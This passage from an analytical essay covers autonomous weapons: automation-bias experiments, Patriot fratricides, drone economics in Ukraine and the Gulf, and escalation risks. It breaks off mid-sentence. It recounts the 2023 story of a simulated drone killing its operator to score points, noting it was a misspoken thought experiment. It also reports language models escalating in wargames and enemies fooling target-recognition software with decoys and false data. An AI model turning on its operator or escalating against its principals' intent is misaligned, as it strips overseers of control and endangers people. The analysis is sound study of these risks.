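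Experiments have measured how readily people defer to a machine's advice. Colin Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), ran two simulated drone missions with more than 500 people in total. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one again without its mark, classified it and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave random advice, and participants could change their answer. When the advice contradicted their answer, they usually changed it, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

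The participants weren't soldiers, and the researchers deliberately made the task hard, so the size of the effect may be different for a trained crew. But the study does cast doubt on the popular remedy of making people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, because these participants had done so and most still deferred to the machine.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn report a larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly wary of its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators defer more to the AI.

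Deference can also keep people from correcting a mistake. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate near the Vincennes, correctly judged Flight 655 to be an airliner but, according to Cox, didn't pass this on because he assumed the more advanced ship had better information. The U.S. Navy summary of the Gettysburg inquiry similarly mentions a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that colleagues didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough.

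The same problem could affect battle-management software that offers a commander a ranked list of plans. Showing the evidence behind each plan would help only if the commander has time to read it. A second operator who works from the raw data and never sees the software's ranking would be a better check, but this would require one more trained person.

### Unfamiliar conditions

Patriot's automatic mode was poorly suited to the 2003 war. Its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where almost anything on the radar would be a threat. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board counted 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. With so few threats among so many friendly flights, even a tiny error rate could produce more false alarms than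 true ones, as with the munitions discussed earlier.

Machine-learned target recognition can fail in a similar way, but less visibly. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had trained on images of a missile taken by one sensor at a slanted angle. When tested on images of several missiles taken by another sensor from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, according to Defense One. It still reported 90% confidence, so an operator who relied on that score would have had no reason to doubt the program's identifications.

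The usual remedy is to test software in realistic conditions and allow its use only in those conditions. Engineers can also add a program that raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. Both help, but nobody can list every condition in advance, and operators will soon ignore or switch off an alarm that sounds constantly in a new theatre of war.

Crews can be just as inflexible. Hawley reports that errors like those in the 2003 war still occurred in Patriot tests years later, especially when events did not go as scripted.

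### Deliberate deception

Unlike bad weather, which makes software fail at random, an enemy looks for the failures that help it most. It can use decoys, camouflage or false signals to make a real target look harmless or a harmless object look like a target.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre describes how eight US Marines tried to reach a robot. Its software had learned to detect people by watching Marines walk around for several days. The eight moved in odd ways or hid inside ordinary objects, and the software detected none of them, though a human guard would have noticed most of them at once.

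Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, expect China to feed false data to uncrewed American jets. They consider having the software run its own validity tests, but note that an enemy who learned a standard test could fool that too. They prefer to station specialists near the front who can update the jets without relying on a vulnerable data link. This is a good way to respond after a new kind of attack has occurred, but it does little to stop the initial attack.

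Combining different sensors makes deception harder, since a decoy has to match the real object's appearance, radar reflection and heat. Decoys have always fooled people too, but a trick that works on one copy of a program will probably work on every copy, so an enemy could save it until it matters most.

### Objectives that miss the commander's intent

Software can follow its instructions exactly and still do something its commander would have forbidden. In 2003 the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered many types available worldwide, although the crews needed to worry only about those that Iraq might have. The Tornado's descent fitted these broad criteria. The Cove's *Lessons learned blue blue air defence capabilities* concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. The British board wanted much tighter criteria based on the actual threat.

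This problem is harder with planning software, because people must specify what counts as a good result. Suppose the software has eight interceptors to assign, and its objective is to destroy as many attackers as possible. Eight drones are heading for an empty warehouse and two missiles for a hospital. If an interceptor has a 90% chance against a drone and 60% against a missile, the software will send all eight after the drones, destroying about seven on average, even though any commander would rather protect the hospital.

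Engineers can fix the problem in this example by giving each target a value, but then someone has to decide how many warehouses are worth one hospital. Engineers can also compare the software's choices with those of experienced commanders across many scenarios, though this catches errors better in ordinary situations than in unusual ones.

A well-known story about a drone killing its operator came from a thought experiment, so it is not evidence of how people lose control of these systems. In 2023 a US Air Force colonel appeared to describe a simulation in which the drone killed its operator because the operator kept preventing it from scoring points, but he soon explained that he had misspoken.

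### Unforeseen interactions

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted targets checked again before Patriot fired. They left the software in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

On 2 April 2003, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Hawley reports that he either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries were still in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the end of its flight, found no ballistic missile, and homed on a nearby US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

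Apart from the false track, each part worked roughly as its designers intended. The standby rule was a reasonable precaution, "ready" was an ordinary order, and seekers are designed to find targets. Hawley calls such events "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when complicated parts interact in unforeseen ways. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, which Hawley considers unfair because the board judged him with hindsight.

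To find such interactions, forces have to train and test together with the equipment and rules they will use in war. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with its carrier group. Even frequent exercises can't cover every combination, though. Ten settings with two positions each already give 1,024 combinations, and a change to any one of them may undo the results of earlier tests. (A later section covers hostile systems that react to each other.)

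### One wrong label, followed to the end

This scenario is invented, but most of its steps have happened somewhere. An airliner near a war zone leaves its route to avoid a storm, and its transponder fails. A bomber crosses its path. Software on a warning aircraft confuses the two tracks and attaches the bomber's hostile label to the airliner. Planning software then assigns an uncrewed jet to intercept the airliner.

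| Time | What happens | Who could stop it | What that person would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | The warning aircraft's software labels the airliner hostile | The operator who watches the tracks | There is no coded reply, and two tracks have just crossed |
| 2 min | Planning software proposes the uncrewed jet | The commander who approves assignments | A hostile symbol, an arrival time and a ranked list of options |
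| 5 min | The jet's radar detects the airliner | The person who supervises this jet and five others | Something large is flying straight at a steady speed |
| 7 min | The jet launches a missile from 40 kilometres away | The same supervisor, if the rules require approval | The hostile label, and a radar contact in the expected place |
| 7 min 30 s | The missile's seeker finds the airliner and locks on | Anyone with an abort link, for about ten seconds | The seeker has "confirmed" the target |

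The seeker's confirmation is almost worthless because the seeker has detected only a large aircraft, which nobody doubted was there, and has not established that it is a bomber. People would probably feel surer at each step, although they have learned hardly anything since the first minute about whether the "bomber" label is correct.

The first operator has the best chance to prevent the attack, because only that person sees the two tracks cross. The supervisor could send the jet closer to look, which would take a few minutes and might expose it to a real bomber's escorts. An air traffic controller who has been talking to the airliner's crew is best placed to identify the plane, but isn't in the chain. In 1988 the Vincennes sent ten radio warnings, none of them on the frequencies that air traffic controllers used. A direct line to civilian controllers may therefore prevent more accidents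 of this kind than an abort button on the missile.

The same number of people approving each attack can let through many more mistakes if their checks aren't independent. Suppose, using invented rates, that the software mislabels an airliner every five days, as in the example in the previous section, and the operator, the commander and the supervisor each catch 90% of the mistakes that reach them. One mistake in a thousand then gets through, or about one every 14 years. If the commander and supervisor mostly rely on the label and catch only 10% each, about 8% get through, or about one every two months.

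### How much can limits, tests and training do?

The oldest safeguard is to limit where and for how long a weapon can attack, and what kind of target it can hit. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes a good example, the American CAPTOR mine of 1979. It lay in deep water, listened for submarines and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one. It ignored surface ships, no civilian craft operated at that depth, and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

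Other weapons have a weaker version of this protection. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s searched everywhere its target could have gone since launch. A ship that travels at speed v for time t can be anywhere in a circle of area

A = π(vt)²

so doubling the delay quadruples the area. At 30 knots, a ship could be anywhere in about 2,400 square kilometres after half an hour and 9,700 after an hour. A short time limit therefore also keeps the search area small. But no limit on area or duration would have saved the airliner in the scenario, which was inside the permitted airspace at the permitted time. A limit on target type fails too if the label itself is wrong.

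An abort link could compensate for some of these weaknesses, but CNAS points out that a data link for LOCAAS, the searching munition described earlier, would have added cost and a new vulnerability. A link also needs someone ready to act quickly, because most missiles would hit something in less than five minutes. During the Gettysburg incident, someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but for almost five minutes the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

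The worst errors should be rare, which makes them hard to detect in testing. If a system makes a certain error with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, testers need about 3/p trials without an error. Showing that a system mislabels fewer than one airliner in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 error-free trials. The RAF's 2005 evaluation used 22 Brimstone missiles, and 22 error-free firings could rule out only error rates above roughly 13%.

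Simulators can provide the test data, but only for situations that somebody thought to simulate. A software update may also invalidate earlier results. Testing is therefore much better at finding faults than at proving that a system is safe.

Patriot training improved after 2003. Crews now learn to question the software's labels, and their exercises include incidents like those in the war. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were still barely longer, and that the Army moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. Hayhurst and colleagues write that the Army still judges whether Patriot units are ready by their equipment, not by how well anyone understands the software. Hawley also doubts that training alone can work, because he thinks it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

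The Air Force chose a more drastic remedy in 2003 and banned Patriot units from firing without its permission. Patriot units shot down no more aircraft in that war. Luckily, there were also no more ballistic missiles to stop. Hawley thinks permission to fire at them would often have come too late.

### People make these mistakes too

Supporters of autonomy reply that people are hardly a safe alternative. In March 2026, on the third day of the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. People familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine that they suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter of shooting them down (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). If so, a trained pilot attacked allied aircraft of a familiar type.

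CNAS blames the Vincennes disaster on mental overload and suggests that better software for combining data might have prevented it. That is plausible, because the ship's computers had the aircraft's correct altitude all along, and even a simple alarm could have alerted the crew that their reports contradicted it. But software that followed the same instructions would still have treated it as a bad sign when an aircraft coming from Iran didn't answer a warning.

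CNAS also cites an analysis that attributed about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in the Afghanistan war to misidentified targets, and most of those misidentifications to human error. Target identification therefore has plenty of room for improvement, but the analysis doesn't show that software would do better. People made nearly all the identifications in that war, so they were bound to make most of the mistakes.

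Software doesn't tire or panic, and it can check a flight plan every second. Even Hawley supports automatic modes against large missile attacks that would overwhelm a human crew. A well-tested system may well make fewer mistakes than people do at a narrow task in familiar conditions, such as shooting down missiles over open sea.

If many weapons share the same software, they may all make mistakes at once. The total number of mistakes also depends on how many attacks an army carries out. If software halves the error rate but makes attacks so cheap that the army carries out three times as many, mistaken attacks rise by half.

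## Does autonomy shift the balance of military power?

Armies accept the risks described in the previous section because they expect autonomy to help them win. Supporters claim that one operator can direct more weapons, jamming stops fewer of them, forces react faster, each strike costs less, and fewer soldiers die. Each of these advantages would help some countries more than others.

Having more weapons per operator is most useful to a country that can build weapons more easily than it can find soldiers, such as Ukraine, which Russia outnumbers. Resistance to jamming helps whichever side has to attack through the other's jammers. Fast reactions help a ship or city under missile attack, but they also help whoever strikes first. Dougherty expects that once nearly every shot hits, a battle could be over in minutes, and the attacker would have a crushing advantage unless the other side had dispersed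 and hidden. Lower costs help poor states and armed groups, though a rich state can buy the same cheap weapons in larger numbers. Lower casualties matter most to armies short of infantry and to governments whose voters won't accept heavy losses.

Most of the evidence concerns remotely piloted drones. These also keep their operators out of danger, and they can be as cheap and accurate as autonomous ones. Autonomy mainly adds speed, resistance to jamming, and the ability for each operator to use more weapons. The success of drones in general is therefore weak evidence about the effects of autonomy.

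### What five drones per operator would be worth

During the First World War the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out why numbers matter so much in a firefight. Let A and B be the numbers of weapons on the two sides, and let α and β be the rates at which one weapon on each side destroys enemy weapons. Each side's losses then depend on how many enemies are firing at it:

dA/dt = −βB and dB/dt = −αA

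Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives Lanchester's square law:

αA² − βB² = constant

A side's strength is αA², where α is the quality of its weapons and A is their number. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and each of its members receives a smaller share of the enemy's fire.

Suppose 100 operators fly one drone each, and α is 1. Their strength is 100², or 10,000. If software lets each operator direct five drones, strength rises 25-fold to 500², or 250,000, all else equal. Against 100 enemy drones of the same quality, about 490 of the 500 would survive.

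All else is rarely equal, and the gain shrinks quickly when the assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Strength compared with 100 piloted drones |
|---|---|
| 500 drones, all else equal | 25 times |
| Each drone is only 40% as effective as a piloted one | 10 times |
| Each drone can attack only once, or both sides have to search for each other | About 5 times |
| Factories can supply only 200 drones | 4 times |
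| Software saves pilots but no other crew | 1.6 times |

The square law describes weapons that can detect every enemy and survive to fire again. A one-way drone destroys itself in its only attack, so 500 of them can hit at most five times as many targets as 100. The gain is also about fivefold if the two sides must search for each other, because a larger force is then easier to find. Lanchester wrote separate equations for that case, in which strength grows in proportion to numbers instead of their square.

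The last row matters most in practice because a strike with one small drone takes a whole team, as the first section explained. If each team has four members and software lets one pilot fly five drones but changes no other job, five drones need 16 people instead of 20. The same 400 people can then fly 125 drones instead of 100. To approach a 25-fold gain, an army would also have to automate the work of the people who watch the sensors and approve the targets, so it would lose the most human control where it gained the most militarily.

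Defences can increase the gain from launching more drones. If the enemy has 80 interceptors that never miss, 20 of 100 drones get through, compared with 420 of 500, so launching five times as many drones gets 21 times as many through. An enemy that can add interceptors as fast as the attacker adds drones removes that gain, so the price of an interceptor is very important.

### Is it cheaper to attack or to defend?

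Analysts often compare attackers' and defenders' spending with a cost-exchange ratio, here the amount a defender spends for each dollar the attacker spends. Some ratios in the 2026 war with Iran were very bad for defenders. Military Times' *Iran can still fire drones and missiles* (2026) quotes an estimate that Gulf states may spend $20 to $28 on defensive fire for every dollar Iran spends on drones. The United Arab Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles between 1 and 8 March, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf*.

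Ukraine has shown that the same kind of drone can be very cheap to stop. Its interceptor drones chase attackers and ram them or explode nearby. A typical interceptor costs about $2,300, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. Ukrainian officials put the interceptors' success rate above 60%, so each kill takes fewer than two interceptors on average and costs less than $4,000, compared with about $4 million for a single Patriot missile.

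The price of the attacking drone is less certain. CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* cites estimates from $20,000 to $80,000 for the Geran-2, Russia's propeller-driven version of the Iranian Shahed. If the drone costs $50,000, then for each dollar of its price a defender spends about 8 cents with interceptor drones and $80 with a single Patriot missile. These figures leave out radars, crews and the many interceptors that never get a target, but such omissions are far too small to explain a thousandfold difference.

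Firing a $4 million missile at a $50,000 drone makes sense if the drone would otherwise destroy a $100 million radar, unless the defender will need that missile for a more dangerous threat. The number of missiles left can therefore matter more than their cost. A report by JINSA, a Washington think tank, estimated that Bahrain may have used up to 87% of its Patriot missiles and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75%, according to Fox News. In The Irish Times' *'It's not sustainable'* (2026), the missile-defence analyst Tom Karako argues that people focus too narrowly on cost imbalances and that stopping the launches matters more. He is right if the defender can reach the launchers. The Gulf states could rely on the United States to do this, but Ukraine's task is much harder because Russia is so large.

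For the attacker, the useful figure is the cost of each drone that gets through. If a drone costs c and defences stop a share p, that cost is

c / (1 − p)

so it doubles when interceptions rise from 80% to 90%. Russia's response to Ukraine's interceptors illustrates this. In 2026 it switched much of its production to jet-powered drones that fly at 500 to 600 kilometres an hour, compared with about 185 for the Geran-2. Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News* puts the cost of a jet-powered Geran-4 at over $100,000, roughly twice that of a Geran-2. The table uses $50,000 and $100,000.

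| Drone and period | Share intercepted | Cost per drone that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Propeller-driven, May 2026 | About 95% | $1,000,000 |
| Jet-powered, September | About 55% | $222,000 |
| Jet-powered, one week in late November | 77% | $435,000 |
| Jet-powered, early December | 80% | $500,000 |

The jets cost twice as much but were much better value in September. Russia launched nearly 7,500 drones in May, of which about 375 would have got through at a 95% interception rate. In September it launched 2,730 jets, and about 1,230 got through. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*, blame Ukraine's leaders for failing to anticipate the change.

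Ukraine has since reversed much of the fall in its interception rate. The December figure comes from its commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, who still called the situation "bloody awful" (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). F-16 fighters make 40% of the kills and are short of missiles. Drapatyi has a reason to overstate Ukraine's success, but the General Staff's weekly count is close to his figure (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). That week, 255 jets and about 70 other drones evaded the defences. At these prices, Ukraine would have to stop about 90% of the jets to make them as poor an investment for Russia as the propeller drones were in May.

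At the front line, drones have so far helped defenders more than attackers, because they make it deadly to move in the open. The Kyiv Independent reported in June that small drones caused about 80% of casualties there and that Russian advances had largely stalled. Against cities, however, cheap drones can favour the attacker.

Autonomy explains little of this so far. The Geran-4's advantage is its speed, and people fly many of the interceptors. Better software would help both sides, but defenders may have more to gain, since a fast drone gives an interceptor pilot little time to steer. It is also easier to automate attacks on drones in the air than attacks on vehicles on a crowded road.

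### Why losing a few warning aircraft can matter more

Losing a warning aircraft makes many other weapons less effective, whereas losing a drone removes only one weapon. CNAS compares losing a warning aircraft to losing the quarterback in American football, partly because the aircraft's crew links forward units with distant headquarters.

Lanchester's law gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a warning aircraft makes each of 100 fighters twice as effective. Losing it halves α and therefore the force's strength, which is equivalent to losing 29 fighters. A force of 10,000 drones that loses 1,000 keeps 81% of its strength. Replacing those 1,000 would take just over two hours at Ukraine's 2025 rate of production, while replacing a warning aircraft takes years.

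A small fleet can also lose the ability to provide continuous coverage suddenly. If it takes four aircraft to keep one in the air around the clock, an air force with five ready to fly can lose one without a gap in coverage, but not two. An enemy with cheap long-range drones has a strong incentive to attack these aircraft on the ground, and CNAS notes that most American ones are hard to disperse because they need long runways and special equipment.

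Losing airborne warning aircraft has a smaller effect on a force that depends less on them. Russia kept bombing Ukraine after losing some of its A-50 warning aircraft, mostly with weapons it could launch at fixed targets from far behind the front. The United States would rely on warning aircraft much more in a war over Taiwan, where its fighters would operate far from ground radars.

### Who can build enough?

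The four countries with the most at stake have very different industrial problems. The figures below for Ukraine and for small American drones are as of June 2026 and come from *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* (Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn). Those for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which are uncrewed American jets, come from *How the Air Force Is Deploying AI* (Collins, 2026). The Russian figures come from Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in making the threat look large. They appear in *Russia builds 3,000 jet drones monthly to counter Ukrainian interceptors, HUR says* (Euromaidan Press), *Russia turns to 500-km/h Geran-4 jet drones to outrun Kyiv's cheap interceptors* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) and *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

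| | Output or orders | Money | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 22,320 small drones ordered under one programme, fewer than 3,000 shipped; over 150 uncrewed combat jets planned by the end of the decade | Nearly $1 billion requested for the jets in fiscal 2027 | Little capacity to make cheap drones |
| China | No reliable public total | No separate public figure | Little recent combat experience |
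| Russia | About 3,000 jet attack drones a month; a target of 7.3 million first-person-view drones in 2026 | $12 billion planned for jet drones and loitering munitions in 2027 | Chinese engines and other parts |
| Ukraine | About 4 million drones in 2025; 5 to 6 million expected in 2026 | €6 billion for drones within a planned EU loan | Money, Russian strikes, Chinese parts |

In 2025, Ukraine made as many drones every two days as the whole American order in the table. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because most Ukrainian drones fly only a short distance. American planners need range, which costs money, because the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. But the slow deliveries show that a large defence budget doesn't quickly produce cheap weapons.

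Ukraine has the opposite problem. Its deputy defence minister said in June that the country could make up to 20 million military drones a year if allies paid for them. Its many small workshops are hard to destroy from the air, and Horowitz and colleagues report that Russia hasn't managed to reduce production meaningfully.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds among October's kills. Even at an 80% interception rate, Russia would have launched about 3,400, which is more than its estimated monthly output. Russia may have raised production or used up a reserve, or Ukraine may be overcounting. If Russia spent all of the planned $12 billion on these drones at $100,000 each, it could buy 120,000, or 10,000 a month.

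China is probably in the strongest industrial position, since both sides in Ukraine depend on Chinese components. Russia's Geran-4 uses Chinese turbojets. Nearly all Ukrainian drones relied on Chinese components in the first year of the war, and about 38% still did in 2025. China could slow either country's production by restricting exports, and it wouldn't face that restriction in a war of its own. It is harder to judge how well China would use its drones than how many it could make, because it hasn't fought a major war since 1979.

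### Cheap chips, open software and weaker forces

The computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones were cheap civilian products, and programs that detect people and vehicles in video are free to download. This makes autonomy much harder to restrict than technologies such as jet engines, because neither the chips nor the software is specifically military.

Armed groups already use drones. Hoffman, Ekici and Ruth mention Islamic State, which built its own aircraft and munitions without a state sponsor, as well as Hamas and the Houthis. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) report in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. They conclude that conflict zones have so far spread human skill, not knowledge of AI. This is to be expected, because a group whose victims have no jammers can fly its drones by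 hand.

If such groups do face jamming, autonomy will become more attractive to them, and they may find it easier to adopt than a careful army would. An army adopting autonomy spends much of its effort collecting images of enemy vehicles and testing whether the software confuses them with civilian ones. A group willing to kill anyone in an area can skip most of that work.

Small states gain more than small groups because they can also build factories and train crews. Iran's drones forced much richer countries to use scarce missiles, and ORF Middle East's *Rewriting the Missile Math* suggests that Iran could recover its full ability to launch drone strikes within six months. The drones made the war more expensive for Iran's enemies, but they did not protect Iran from American and Israeli bombing or bring it close to military equality. Defences are spreading too. In April 2026 Ukraine signed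 ten-year drone agreements with Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Qatar.

### Is this a military revolution?

Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) gave the best-known negative answer in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*. They argue that since the 1960s sensors and missiles have made the sky so deadly that air warfare is a contest between hiding and finding, for drones as for any other aircraft. Winning takes radars, electronic warfare, skilled people and good coordination, which all favour armies that are already strong. Dougherty also expects battles to become contests to find the enemy, but concludes that robotic weapons will transform armies. They therefore disagree mainly about whether cheap machines can do the hiding and finding.

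Calcara and colleagues tested the claims that drones favour attackers, help weak states catch up and end close combat. They examined Libya, Syria and the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, which many people saw as a triumph for Azerbaijan's drones. Azerbaijan was the stronger side and had extensive Turkish help, while Armenian troops moved in the open by day without layered air defences. In the most important battle, about 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days to the town of Shusha. Fog kept the drones away, and soldiers fought for the town at close range.

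The paper's findings still hold for the large drones it studied, which weigh over 600 kilograms. The war in Ukraine also supports part of its wider argument. By May 2026, good defences were stopping about 95% of propeller-driven attack drones, and infantry still has to hold ground. But the paper predicted that drones would depend on expensive and complex support. Small attack drones need much less of it, and for several years they have caused most of the casualties in this war between two large armies.

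The evidence that drones help the weaker side is mixed. Horowitz and colleagues attribute Ukraine's recapture of 78 square miles in five days in February 2026 largely to drones. Ukraine also restricted Russia's use of Starlink satellite links that month (Zagorodnyuk 2026, *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*), so Russian communication problems may explain some of the gain. Ukraine has also received a great deal of Western aid, and Russia has copied or matched many of Ukraine's drones. Drones have probably helped Ukraine avoid defeat, but they haven't cancelled Russia's advantages in people and money.

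Federico Borsari of CEPA, a Washington think tank, expects autonomy's effects to come more slowly and less evenly than enthusiasts suggest. Onboard computing uses power and adds weight, which reduces range and payload. Armies need years to work out how to use new systems together, especially in an alliance such as NATO. Governments may also hesitate to field weapons that could cause unintended escalation.

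The point about computing is now the weakest, since Russia fits homing software to cheap foam drones as standard. Other physical limits remain, and the Geran-4's extra speed greatly reduced its range. Slow American deliveries support the point about armies. Russia's probable use of V2U drones that choose their own targets suggests that at least one government is less cautious than Borsari hoped. He also reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that learn and change their own behaviour, which excludes the Harpy. This definition makes it easier to defend his claim that nobody has used such weapons, but a weapon can affect the balance of power without learning.

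Meduza's *The weapons of tomorrow* (2025) describes some sceptics' reply that Western armies only have to learn to fight drones, not build millions of them. The war with Iran weakened this argument, because the Gulf states ran short of their excellent missiles and the best available answer was to buy large numbers of cheap drones for defence.

Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister, makes the strongest case that a revolution has begun. He argues that earlier precision weapons let small forces defeat large ones, but that such weapons are now cheap enough to use in huge numbers. He reports that drone units make up 20% of Ukraine's forces and cause over 80% of enemy casualties. On these figures, drone units cause about 16 times as many casualties per person as the rest of the forces. But the other soldiers also hold ground and move supplies, and drones would achieve much less without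 them.

Zagorodnyuk's test for a revolution is whether armies that keep their old methods stop being competitive. Drones now come close to meeting that test against armoured columns that advance in the open. There is much less evidence that autonomy meets it, and Zagorodnyuk calls its role "growing, but still uneven". No army is known to have lost a major battle because its enemy's weapons chose their own targets.

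## Could autonomous systems start or widen a war?

No war is known to have begun because a weapon chose the wrong target by itself. Researchers who worry that one could have four routes in mind:

- A government mistakes a malfunction for a deliberate attack.
- Opposing systems react to each other faster than people can intervene.
- A government strikes first because it thinks waiting would be worse.
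- Leaders take more risks because no crew is exposed.

Any of these routes could lead to war or to escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. But evidence about one route is often useless for assessing another. For example, how officers respond to the loss of a drone has little bearing on whether two swarms would trigger each other's attacks.

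### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose an armed drone mistakes a patrol boat for a threat and sinks it. The boat's government can't inspect the drone's software, and it knows that an enemy who had ordered the attack would also blame a malfunction. In a crisis, when both sides expect an attack, the government may well retaliate. The drone's owner knows that nobody ordered the sinking, so it sees the retaliation as unprovoked and responds.

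People have also carried out attacks that their governments did not order. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) recalls that during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American aircraft without permission from Moscow. This nearly led to American strikes on air defences there, but President Kennedy held back, and the crisis ended the next day. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner, Flight 655. Iran called the attack deliberate, yet about two weeks later it accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq. Governments can therefore avoid escalating after a deadly incident if they don't want a wider war and have time to think.

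Autonomy could make such incidents more frequent, because an army can keep far more drones than crewed aircraft on patrol. In an invented example, one side flies 40 armed patrols a day, and its software makes one false engagement per 1,000 patrols, or one every 25 days. If half of these draw return fire, the two sides exchange fire every 50 days. If people on the other side check before firing back, and only one false engagement in twenty draws return fire, an exchange occurs every 500 days.

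When exchanges occur at random, once every T days on average, the chance of at least one during a crisis that lasts t days is

1 − e^(−t/T)

The table applies this to a crisis of 30 days.

| Situation | One false engagement every | One exchange of fire every | Chance of an exchange in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 patrols, half of errors draw return fire | 25 days | 50 days | 45% |
| People check before firing back | 25 days | 500 days | 6% |
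| No checks, but software errs a tenth as often | 250 days | 500 days | 6% |
| Checks, but 400 patrols a day | 2.5 days | 50 days | 45% |
| Checks, but the crisis triples the error rate | 8 days | 167 days | 16% |

Human checks help as much here as making the software ten times more reliable, and a tenfold increase in patrols cancels either gain. But the people checking are on the other side, so a country with unreliable drones depends on its enemy's patience. The numbers are also calculated as if incidents were independent, but after one mistake a government might ground its drones, or move them closer to the enemy and allow them to fire sooner.

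A country can at least reduce its own errors without anyone else's agreement. According to Breaking Defense, experts in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought the United States and its allies should adopt new safety protocols for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to join or broke its word.

The wargame closest to the patrol-boat example is in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). Its 214 players, who had backgrounds in universities, intelligence, the armed forces or government, worked in 48 teams. Each team advised the American president during a fictional standoff between an aircraft carrier group and many small Chinese militia boats near Taiwan.

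The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training, but neither had a detectable effect on the recommendations. In the scenario, the president then used the weapon regardless of what the teams had recommended, and it misfired, causing casualties among the militia. The teams next had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and China's aim did affect their choices. After the accident, about 94% of the teams that had acted aggressively in the first round took aggressive action again, as did about 65% of the teams that had first tried to calm the situation.

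This suggests the side at fault often won't back down after an accident. But the players represented the country that owned the weapon, and they knew it had misfired. The game didn't test whether Chinese leaders would believe it was an accident. It also had no version in which a person caused the same casualties, so it can't isolate the effect of the machine.

In three survey experiments, Americans blamed a drone's military operator less for civilian deaths as the drone became more autonomous. *Algorithmic Aversion?* tested whether the risk of accidents and doubts about who is responsible change public attitudes to autonomous weapons, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, from 2026, extended such experiments beyond the United States. These surveys mainly concern support for using the weapons, so they also don't show how people would react if a foreign machine had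 just killed their own sailors. A victim's government might forgive a machine's error more easily, or it might be angrier because nobody would face punishment.

Some researchers have replaced the human players with language models. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models simulate teams in their game, and the models chose actions at the same rate as people for between 9 and 16 of the 21 options. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that models acting independently tended to escalate and build up arms. The models in both studies are now obsolete. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used AI players in a simulated border crisis between two nuclear-armed states and argued that nobody yet knows why such players escalate.

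These games provide little evidence about weapons software. A language model in a wargame reads a briefing and picks a policy for a whole country, while the software in a drone labels objects and steers. The drone software is likely to fail by mislabelling a boat rather than by choosing war. The games are more relevant to governments that ask language models for advice in a crisis.

### When machines react to machines

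In the patrol-boat example, people still decide whether to retaliate. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe a crisis in which they don't. Both authors belong to a group that campaigns for arms control of military robots. Their argument runs as follows:

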